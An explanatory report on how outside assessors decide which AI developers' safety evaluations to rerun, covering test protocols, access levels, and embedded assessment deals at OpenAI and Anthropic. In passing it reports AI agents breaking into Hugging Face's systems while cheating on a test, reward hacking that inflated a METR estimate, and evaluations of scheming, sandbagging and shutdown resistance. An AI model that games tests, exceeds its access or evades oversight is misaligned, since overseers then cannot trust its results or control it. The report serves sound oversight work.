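# How third parties choose which AI developer safety evaluations to replicate

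## What replicating a safety evaluation means, and why only some are rerun

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also test the safeguards that should block such help. Both kinds of test are called safety evaluations. The developer usually runs them itself and publishes a summary. An assessor is a person or body outside the developer that checks its safety claims, such as a non-profit evaluator, an audit firm or a government institute. Assessors may want more than the summary, and the most direct check is replication, in which the assessor repeats the developer's test, following the original procedure as closely as possible, to see whether the result holds.

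Even a careful reading of the developer's summary is a poor substitute for rerunning the evaluation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives an evaluation's precise conditions or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

### The parts of a test

A score depends on many small choices about which questions to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, calls the full set of these choices the "protocol" in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

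An invented example makes this concrete. A developer reports twelve safety tests on a new model, and an assessor can afford to rerun four. One of the twelve has these parts:

- The model is a checkpoint, one saved version, and the version that customers later use may differ from it.
- The tasks are 200 questions, each of which describes a failed virology experiment and asks what went wrong.
- The harness is everything through which the model attempts a task: the prompt, a search tool, the software that controls the exchange. The developer also sets a budget, a limit on how much text the model may produce per question.
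- The grader is a second AI model that compares each answer with an expert's answer key.
- The threshold is 60% correct. At or above that score, the developer's own policy requires extra safeguards.

The invented model gets 112 questions right, or 56%, so the developer releases it without the extra safeguards. Eight more correct answers would have reversed the decision.

Real release decisions follow a similar path but involve more judgement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an association of AI developers, describes two stages. Staff first assess whether the model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, they add mitigations (refusal training, filters, monitoring) and then assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The thresholds are often descriptions of abilities rather than scores. One example, from the Forum's *Frontier Capability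 Assessments* (2025), is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Someone at the company then has to decide whether the model's test scores show that it has that ability.

The harness and the budget can affect an evaluation's result considerably. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An assessor who reran such a test on the smaller budget would get a lower score without finding any mistake in the original.

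### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments by purpose. In confirmation, the assessor checks whether the developer's existing tests support its conclusions. In robustness work, the assessor tests the same safety claims with independent methods, or attacks the safeguards as a malicious user would. In supplementation, outside specialists design or run tests for which the developer lacks the knowledge or staff, and they don't review any earlier claim.

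The Frontier Model Forum, which produced this scheme, is an interested party. According to its *Our mission* page, member firms fund it through fees and their representatives sit on its operating board. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the Forum is funded by the developers whose practice it describes. The Forum says its report records what member firms do or have considered and does not prescribe a standard. The report is therefore decent evidence of how developers think about outside checks, but weak evidence of how much checking would be enough. The Forum also promised a follow-up that would map its categories onto the established testing and accreditation terms used in other industries, but its *Publications* page, with entries up to the end of July 2026, lists no such document.

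Replication belongs to confirmation, where the Forum sets it beside two kinds of review. The three find different errors.

| Form of confirmation | What the assessor does | Errors it can find | Errors it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replication | Runs the developer's test again | Mistakes in carrying out the test; scores that hinge on small changes in wording or settings; biased scoring | A test that measures the wrong thing; a bad inference from score to conclusion |
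| Methodology review | Studies the design, scoring rules and statistics without running anything | Questions that measure general knowledge instead of a dangerous skill; gaps in coverage; tests too easy or too hard to be informative | Bugs and faults that appear only when the test runs |
| Holistic review | Traces the argument from the results to the safety conclusion | Unstated assumptions; selective use of evidence; treating a lack of evidence of danger as proof of safety | Safeguards that work on paper and fail in use; new ways around them; later changes to the system |

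In the invented virology test, if the developer's software dropped the last line of every prompt, a rerun from the written instructions would probably expose the error, but a reviewer reading those instructions would see nothing wrong. If the 200 questions came from an undergraduate textbook, a rerun would produce 56% again, and the score would still be weak evidence about whether the model could help with weapons. If the test was sound but the developer concluded from it that the model could not help with any biological weapon, including bacteria and toxins, only someone examining the argument would be likely to object.

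An exact replication also repeats the original evaluation's errors. OpenAI describes an evaluation of its model GPT-5.4 by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that estimates how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete at a given reliability. The first estimate was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut in the task or its scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An assessor who repeated the procedure with the same automatic scoring and never read the transcripts could well have confirmed the 13-hour estimate.

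### The same test, new questions, or another method

People use "replication" loosely for activities that answer different questions.

In a strict replication, the assessor uses the same 200 questions, the same harness and the same grader. If the two scores agree, that shows the original was not a mistake or a fluke, but not that the model would do equally well or badly on other questions of the same kind. The obvious worry is contamination, where the questions or close variants of them were in the model's training data. The model can then score well on them twice and do worse on unseen ones.

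An assessor can instead write 200 new questions to the same specification and keep the rest of the protocol unchanged. A large drop in the score would suggest contamination, or an original set that happened to suit the model. It might also mean the new questions are harder, so the assessor needs an independent measure of difficulty, such as human experts' scores on both sets. The Forum's scheme has no separate category for this exercise, which falls somewhere between replication and robustness.

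The last option is to drop the test and measure the same property another way. For the invented virology example, an assessor might recruit novices, give half of them the model and half only an internet search, and compare how far each group gets with a harmless laboratory procedure. The Frontier Model Forum counts independent methods as robustness work, and observes that confidence grows when several parties reach similar conclusions using different methods. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because if the novices with the model do well but the model scores poorly on the question test, either measurement could be wrong. A failed rerun in the strict sense has fewer likely causes, namely the procedure, the model version or chance.

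People disagree about whether assessors should spend their time rerunning a developer's tests or designing their own. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to set their own metrics and criteria, not merely validate approaches that the company has preselected. The objection has force, because a developer who chose twelve undemanding tests would pass a perfect replication of all twelve. But release decisions and the developer's stated reasoning for them depend on the developer's numbers, so somebody has to answer the narrow question of whether those numbers are right, which rerunning the tests can do.

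In published practice, third parties mostly do something other than rerun a developer's evaluations. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the company's outside assessments into three kinds, none of which is a rerun of OpenAI's own tests: independent evaluations by assessors using their own methods, methodology reviews, and sessions in which subject experts probe the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' written safety policies, gives OpenAI 25% on replication by third parties, partly because its policy contains no explicit commitment to have any evaluation replicated.

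### Why assessors rerun only a few tests

According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors might rerun a whole set of tests when the risks are high and resources are available. More commonly, several constraints lead them to replicate only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

Computing is the most obvious cost of rerunning an evaluation. Suppose another of the twelve invented tests sets ten hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each and a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. A full rerun could use 10 billion tokens, and fixing bugs in the set-up could take more. The developer has costs too. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points to the staff time companies spend overseeing outside evaluators and the security measures that deeper access requires.

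Time before release is often even shorter. Charnock and colleagues find that outside evaluators still get days rather than weeks. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies deceptive behaviour in models, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the longest continuous access for any outside evaluator was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists public statements on testing time up to April 2026. The list should be treated with some caution because an AI model did much of the research, the blogger only spot-checked it, and many developers disclose no durations. According to the list, the UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and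 Apollo declined to issue a formal assessment of that model because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. The list also reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such work. Evaluators used much of their time for tests of their own, and an assessor with one week would have to cut some of those to rerun the developer's tests.

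Reruns also require people with the right skills. A rerun in biology needs somebody who understands both AI testing and biology, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that few outside organisations can do such work rigorously and securely. For gpt-oss, a model that anyone may download and modify, OpenAI's own staff tested whether a malicious user could retrain it to reach the "High" risk level in biology or hacking by trying to do so themselves. OpenAI did not ask outsiders to repeat the experiment because, it said, the work was resource-intensive and few organisations beyond the major AI companies have the infrastructure and skill. Instead, outside assessors reviewed the methods and results over several weeks, and OpenAI says their comments led to changes in the final procedure. The reviewers worked from material that OpenAI supplied, so they would have missed any fault in the runs that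 left no trace in that material.

Even an assessor with money, time and staff may lack the materials needed to rerun an evaluation. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, set out what an outsider would need to evaluate common kinds of safety claim and what developers typically withhold. For a claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful requests, the missing material includes the requests and the graders' instructions. For a claim that expert attackers found no dangerous help with weapons, developers almost never publish the protocol or the reasoning behind the threshold. The researchers argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. They rank claims using labels such as "minimal" and "near zero", based on their reading of transparency surveys rather than on attempted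 reruns, so the ranking is better treated as an informed judgement than as a measurement. Not all of this secrecy is self-serving. Prompts that draw out weapons knowledge are themselves hazardous, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping test questions or answers private so that they do not leak into training data.

Finally, a model's results vary from run to run, so a single repeat may be inconclusive. If a repeat of the invented virology test gave 59% instead of 56%, the assessor could not tell from that figure alone whether the original was wrong. Repeating the test several times helps, but it multiplies the cost.

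Most of a developer's evidence will therefore reach outsiders second-hand. Buck, a writer on the forum LessWrong who works at the research group Redwood, distinguishes generating facts about a model from analysing facts that others have generated, and suspects that third parties will generate only a small subset of the facts relevant to judging the risk. If so, the few tests that are rerun must also serve as evidence about the rest, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the assessor chose which tests to rerun. Official guidance offers little help with that choice so far. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts that evaluators with limited resources must prioritise, but calls it an open question which items should come first.

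## Who decides what is rerun, and what access it takes

An assessor can rerun only the tests that a developer gives it access to, so choosing what to rerun starts with negotiating access. The assessor and developer can divide the decision in roughly three ways. The developer can provide a list of tests to repeat. The two sides can agree on a scope, such as the biology tests for one model. Or the assessor can choose any tests within limits that both sides have accepted.

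### A list, an agreed scope or a free choice

The reasons for letting the developer write the list are mostly practical. Its staff know which results the release decision depended on, and an outsider might need weeks to work that out. They can also prepare one secure set-up and show hazardous material to as few people as possible, which matters when the prompts draw out weapons knowledge or the attacks still work on a released product.

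In the invented example, the developer would probably offer four tests with tidy code and clear results, which needn't be dishonest. But if three of the twelve tests contain errors and the developer has a fair idea which, its list could easily include none of them, whereas four tests picked at random would include at least one about three times in four. Successful reruns from the developer's list would therefore be weak evidence about the other eight tests.

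OpenAI prefers to agree the scope of an assessment with the assessor. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in September 2026 the company published four areas for outside assessment and seven principles, which include time to fix findings before publication. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists the areas: safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use), critical safeguards, dangerous capabilities, and serious incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions. Under the principles, both sides jointly define what is assessed, and the assessor gets proportionate access within legal, security and intellectual-property limits.

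This has advantages. Everyone knows what question the work is supposed to answer, the developer can have data and staff ready, and the assessor can walk away from bad terms. But walking away is a weak threat. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the companies "have all the bargaining power". The same article reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology skills, five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, and in the end it got four days. An assessor also has to agree the scope before it has seen the material, when it is least able to tell which tests look doubtful.

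Letting the assessor choose freely within a boundary solves some of these problems. The developer can't polish only the tests that will be checked, because it doesn't know which ones they are. The assessor can also follow leads, for instance by checking another test with the same grader after finding an odd transcript. Developers can reasonably object that they would have to expose far more confidential material than the assessor ends up using, and that each outsider with wide access adds another way for model weights or hazardous prompts to leak. Charnock and colleagues take the security risks seriously but think technical measures and safeguards borrowed from other industries can probably contain them. The objection also seems weaker for replication than for most outside work, because the developer has already run all twelve tests and should have the code and transcripts in order.

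How much the freedom is worth depends on where the boundary lies, and recent agreements differ a good deal on that.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. On 12 September, after Anthropic had pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" too. OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems.

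The agreement with Transluce, a non-profit research lab, comes closest to replication because it is about OpenAI's own tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks from early December examining how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. They can also read transcripts of earlier runs and safety-case documents, and use some of their own tools and evaluations. This access covers much of what a rerun requires, but Transluce describes the job as a review and doesn't promise to repeat any particular test.

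Transluce will see only "select" evaluations. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant the request. Transluce says it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how any refusals affected its conclusions.

METR has more freedom to choose what it examines, but within a narrower scope. Under OpenAI's terms, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training that rewards successful attempts). Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can revise its searches and experiments as it learns more. It may query saved checkpoints and read transcripts from training and testing, as well as records from the systems that monitor for misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's own proposal was broader. The two have tentatively agreed to a second assessment,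 of the monitoring systems, but haven't settled its scope.

Apollo Research and OpenAI negotiated the scope of Apollo's access. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months on four questions about whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Apollo will see relevant code, datasets and training run results, and can query intermediate checkpoints. Its access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible or would threaten security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unflattering. Apollo probably could not check that promise without knowing what the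 withheld material contained.

Goodfire's work looks least like an outside check. The company studies the internal workings of models, and at OpenAI it will help monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work.

OpenAI also influences what Apollo and Transluce can publish. It can ask them to redact confidential information, including evidence behind their conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish any results on internal-only models. If it reran a test on such a model and got a different score from OpenAI's, the finding would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both assessors may say publicly how the restrictions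 affected their conclusions.

### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

Critics immediately objected that the assessors don't have the same access as employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

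The critics seem to be right about the September pledge specifically. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Some of the critics have a quarrel with the company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, and OpenAI had recently fired three of the researchers who called the terms a retreat. But most of the restrictions they complain about appear in the assessors' own announcements.

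There are also signs that Apollo is unhappy with its agreement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The article is short and gives little context, so the remark deserves some caution. If the report is accurate, the two sides interpreted the agreed scope quite differently, which is a risk whenever they define a scope in words before the work begins.

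Much of the missing access doesn't matter for a strict rerun. An assessor can repeat a test without access to Slack, but might well need it to find out that the test exists. If the invented developer had run fifteen tests and reported twelve, an assessor working only from those twelve might never learn of the other three, because the only clue could be a chance remark from an engineer.

### Anthropic and Accenture

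Anthropic has promised broader access, but to an assessor with closer commercial ties. It named the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, is leading the work, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says these evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. In principle, that should be enough to rerun almost any test, and perhaps to discover tests that Anthropic never reported.

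Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. NPR describes the group's purpose as promoting Anthropic's tools to businesses, and found no mention of the possible conflict of interest in either company's press release. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce, by comparison, takes no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and workspace.

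An assessor that is free to choose its tests may still choose easy ones to keep its client happy. This is more of a concern with Anthropic's arrangement, whereas OpenAI's agreements limit which tests assessors can choose. It isn't obvious which problem is worse, though the financial incentive seems easier to fix. Anthropic says it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding, and acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding remain unsettled.

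### What a faithful rerun needs

Whoever picks the tests, the assessor needs the ingredients that the developer used:

- The same checkpoint. In its answer to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. If the developer's published score comes from the final version, a rerun on an early one could differ simply because training continued.
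- The exact prompts, including any standing instructions and worked examples that the model sees before the question.
- The harness. OpenAI warns that a standardised harness can understate a model's capability when it lacks features that help with the task. An assessor who substitutes its own harness may be measuring the substitution.
- The grading rubric and, where the grader is a model, that model's version and instructions. In the invented virology test, a grader that gave credit for half-right answers could push the score from 56% past the 60% threshold with no change in the model under test.
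- The safeguard settings. A test of raw capability may need a version without refusals or filters, and a test of the safeguards needs exactly the filters that customers will face.
- The budget of tokens, time and attempts for each task.
- The raw transcripts of the original run. If the two scores differ, the assessor can compare the runs question by question and find where they part.

Safeguard settings are easy to get wrong in a rerun because developers keep changing them until launch. For example, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had dealt with a problem in GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own campaign of outside attacks had confirmed the final configuration. The UK AI Security Institute couldn't properly test that configuration, so it couldn't confirm the result, and anything it had learned from earlier settings was evidence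 about a slightly different product.

Assessors can get several of these materials without working in the developer's offices. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness, all of which would be useful in a rerun. METR used this access to run its own suite of software tasks. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published.

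As with contaminated questions, even a rerun with everything needed to repeat the test won't show whether the developer trained the model to do well on it. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, on tests of whether a model resists being shut down. He argues that an outsider can't tell whether the developer trained for a good result on these tests without seeing records such as the training data.

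### Levels of access and levels of assurance

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but does not define it in practical terms. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access to fill this gap, each combining access to the model with information about it. They wrote the levels for evaluations of dangerous capabilities in general, so any claim about which reruns a level would allow is an inference from what a rerun requires.

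| Level | Access to the model | Information | Reruns it would permit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box: the assessor sends inputs and reads outputs | Minimal | Tests whose whole protocol is public; otherwise only new questions of a similar kind |
| AL2 | Grey-box: partial access beyond ordinary inputs and outputs | Substantial | Strict reruns of most question sets and computer tasks, if the information includes the harness and rubric |
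| AL3 | White-box: full access to the model's weights and internal activity | Comprehensive | In addition, tests that retrain the model or examine its internals |

For the hypothetical virology test, AL2 would probably be enough. At AL1 the assessor could ask the model 200 questions, but couldn't interpret a difference of a few percentage points without the developer's search tool and the grader's instructions. For tests that retrain the model, even full access to the weights may not be enough, as the gpt-oss case showed.

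Brundage and colleagues grade audits rather than access, on a scale of AI Assurance Levels that runs from AAL-1, an audit of a particular system within a limited time, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. An isolated rerun through the developer's own interface would probably belong near the bottom of that scale, because the assessor has to trust that the model it reaches is the one the developer tested or released. Such a rerun protects well against honest mistakes but much less well against a developer willing to substitute another model.

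### What laws and promises require

Companies that sign the voluntary EU code commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, but the evaluators can run their own tests without repeating any of the developer's. The commitment does not apply if the model is similar in safety to one already assessed, or if the company searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none.

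California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to report how much third-party evaluators were involved with a new model. These requirements cover only disclosure, so a developer could comply by reporting that no third party had rerun its evaluations.

Illinois adopted an audit law in July 2026, so NPR's report that autumn that no law mandated third-party evaluations was too sweeping. Unless a statute specifies that tests be rerun, however, an auditor could check the company's records against its written policy and never query the model. An auditor could do the same under the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September, in which they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety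 practices.

Companies' own policies don't fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, scores twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, and the totals range from 8% to 35%. Third-party replication is scored separately, and the 25% already mentioned is OpenAI's score for it. Because these scores measure written commitments, they don't show whether a company has let outsiders rerun its tests.

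Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum. It sets minimum operating conditions and has evaluators answer questions about those conditions and their conflicts of interest. AEF-1 doesn't require developers to let anyone rerun their tests, but it makes the terms of access easier to see. For example, SecureBio's missing day with Astra is public knowledge because SecureBio filled in the AEF-1 disclosure.

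## Linking the developer's safety claims to the tests behind them

Once access is agreed, the assessor needs a list of the tests it could rerun. The list is more useful if the assessor starts from the developer's safety claims and works back to the tests. For each claim, the assessor records the tests that support it, the assumptions that connect those tests to the claim, and the decision that depends on the claim. Copying the results from the developer's published report would be quicker, but that list would only show what the developer measured. Without knowing why each result mattered, the assessor couldn't tell which errors would change a decision.

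### The invented developer's list

The invented developer's twelve tests cover three hazards: five concern biological misuse, four cyberattack, and three loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes and people struggle to stop it. The virology test and the hacking tasks are two of the twelve. Three others are also useful as examples:

- Test A has 300 questions on laboratory work with dangerous bacteria. The model got 126 right, or 42%. At 50%, the developer's policy would require extra safeguards.
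- Test B is an attack on layered safeguards. The developer concedes that the model knows enough to help someone break into a company's network, and relies on refusal training, a filter on requests and a monitor that reads the replies. Hired attackers made 59 attempts to get such help past all three layers, and none succeeded.
- Test C is a set of 100 short requests for spam emails, of which the model refused 97. It takes less than an hour to run, and the hazard is a nuisance more than a danger.

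Part of the assessor's list for this invented developer might look like this:

| Safety claim | Supporting tests | Assumptions | Decision that depends on the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model can't give serious help with a biological weapon | Test A (42%, threshold 50%); the virology test (56%, threshold 60%) | The tested checkpoint matches the released one; elicitation came close to what an attacker could achieve; a model that scores below the thresholds can't give serious help | Release without the extra safeguards |
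| Customers can't get serious hacking help past the safeguards | Test B (0 successes in 59 attempts) | The hired attackers were as skilled and patient as real ones; customers face the same safeguards that the attackers faced | Release to everyone, not only to vetted customers |
| The model rarely helps with spam | Test C (97 refusals in 100 requests) | The requests resemble those that spammers would make | None |

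The list shows that no decision depends on test C, a fact that an assessor working from the published scores could easily miss. It also shows that the biological claim holds only if both of its test results do, because a score above either threshold would trigger the extra safeguards.

### Getting the claims into words

Real claims are often vaguer than these, and the assessor may have to pin them down with the developer. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) contains a good example of a short claim list. It covers the four questions about subversion that Apollo will examine at OpenAI, stated as claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

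1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and attacks by testers suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
3. The model never attempted it during use inside the company.
4. The developer would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Only the claim about evaluations depends mainly on tests that someone could rerun. An assessor would need training records to check the claim about incentives, and logs to check the claim about internal use. The claim about internal use also depends on the claim about detection. If subversive reasoning would go undetected, finding none in the logs is weak evidence that the model never attempted subversion.

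The wording of a claim can greatly affect what a test can show about it. In October, Apollo wrote of evaluations suggesting that a model has no propensity for subversion. In November, when it announced its pilot with OpenAI, Apollo described the same item as whether evaluations can elicit subversion. An assessor can answer the November question by running evaluations, but the October claim also requires an inference from how the model behaves in tests to how it behaves elsewhere. The assessor should record the version that the release decision depends on, usually the broader one.

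A third party can get a developer's claims in writing by sending it a questionnaire. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to "key claims" from a questionnaire that METR had written for its pilot Frontier Risk Report. The third party can also use the questionnaire to ask about matters on which the developer has made no claim. For example, a long safety report could easily leave out whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment, or whether the developer's internal AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. METR has published proposals for analysing these and other questions.

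### What published reports leave out

The assessor will probably fill in what it can of the list from the developer's published report, but there is good evidence that this won't be much. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote a checklist of what developers should report about question-based tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time.

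Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and another eight were met only in part. No report met the other seven. The missing items included full details of elicitation, example questions, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. An assessor can't repeat a test without the elicitation details, or judge whether it measures the hazard without an example question. Anthropic's report, for instance, gave results for 33 private questions on biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether these required planning or only recalling facts. If the developer hasn't said which results would have changed its conclusion, the assessor can't tell how that conclusion depends on the score.

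Omitting even a small detail about a test can mislead assessors. OpenAI tested o3 on a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%. SecureBio later recommended a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI stated which version it had used, but not how that choice might affect the result. An assessor who used the recommended version could have mistaken the 44% for a failed replication. One who used OpenAI's version would have got about 59% for both models and missed the improvement.

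The comparison is now rather old and covers only three reports from spring 2025, in a single risk area. Reed and colleagues' impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time. Reed and both colleagues also helped write the STREAM standard, so they were judging the reports against their own idea of good practice, although they invited the companies to dispute the findings. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not allow replication, because the test may involve a private model, harness or set of questions.

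### Asking for the tests that nobody reported

A list drawn only from the published report also misses whatever the report omits. The assessor should ask for every test that the developer ran on the model or its safeguards, including abandoned tests, earlier versions of the reported tests, and results from other checkpoints. It should also ask for results with and without safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues warn that reporting only results with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. They also cite cases from ordinary capability testing in which companies tried several variants of a model to get a good score on a particular benchmark, and they think similar problems could arise in safety testing.

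Suppose the invented developer had attacked its safeguards three times before test B, succeeded each time, and fixed the weakness it found. Those fixes are sensible, but the final 59 attempts might then consist largely of methods the developer had already learned to block, which would make 0 successes weaker evidence that the safeguards work. A third party would discover this by reading the records of the earlier attacks, but not by repeating the same 59 attempts.

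Developers can fairly object to handing over everything. Their staff run many exploratory tests with broken code or half-written questions, and an outsider could easily mistake a bug for a dangerous result. A reasonable compromise is a short entry for each unreported test, giving its date, the checkpoint, the result and the reason for leaving it out. The assessor can then ask for details of the few that look important. A dishonest developer could still leave tests off the list, but it would then be making a false statement instead of just staying silent.

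### Finding the critical assumptions

By this stage the list may contain dozens of assumptions, most of which don't matter much. An assumption is critical if the developer's safety conclusion would fail without it. The assessor tests this by supposing that the assumption is false, leaving everything else as it is, and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

One of several assumptions behind Test A in the invented example is that the answer key is correct. If the key were wrong on six of the 300 questions, correcting it would raise the score by at most two percentage points, to 44%. The model would still be below the 50% threshold, so errors of that size would not change the conclusion.

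Another assumption is that elicitation came close to what an attacker could achieve. If an attacker with better prompts and a few more tools could add ten points, the score would be 52%, and the developer's own policy would require the extra safeguards. This makes the assumption critical. It wouldn't have been if the model had scored 12%, because ten more points would have left it far below the threshold. An assessor therefore has to ask whether an assumption could be wrong and, if so, by how much it could plausibly be wrong.

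The assumption that the tested and released checkpoints match is also critical, because the original result would not show whether later training had pushed the score past 50%.

Some assumptions become critical only in combination, as in a safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argues that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It says a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances), and it offers its tests as evidence that Gemini lacks at least one of the two.

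Neither the stealth tests nor the situational awareness tests are critical alone, because the conclusion could still rest on one set if the other were wrong. But both sets could be wrong if the model was sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), so the assumption that it wasn't is critical. The premise that a scheming model needs both abilities is also critical, because without it the conclusion wouldn't follow even if every test result were correct.

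### The external review of DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) challenged both of these assumptions. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They followed Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method for finding any credible doubt that could change a conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then checked the logic step by step, worked out for itself the possible routes to severe harm, and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments against relying on the original.

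The reviewers relied on published material, except that DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and had the chance to comment on a draft near the end. They examined the argument but did not rerun the tests.

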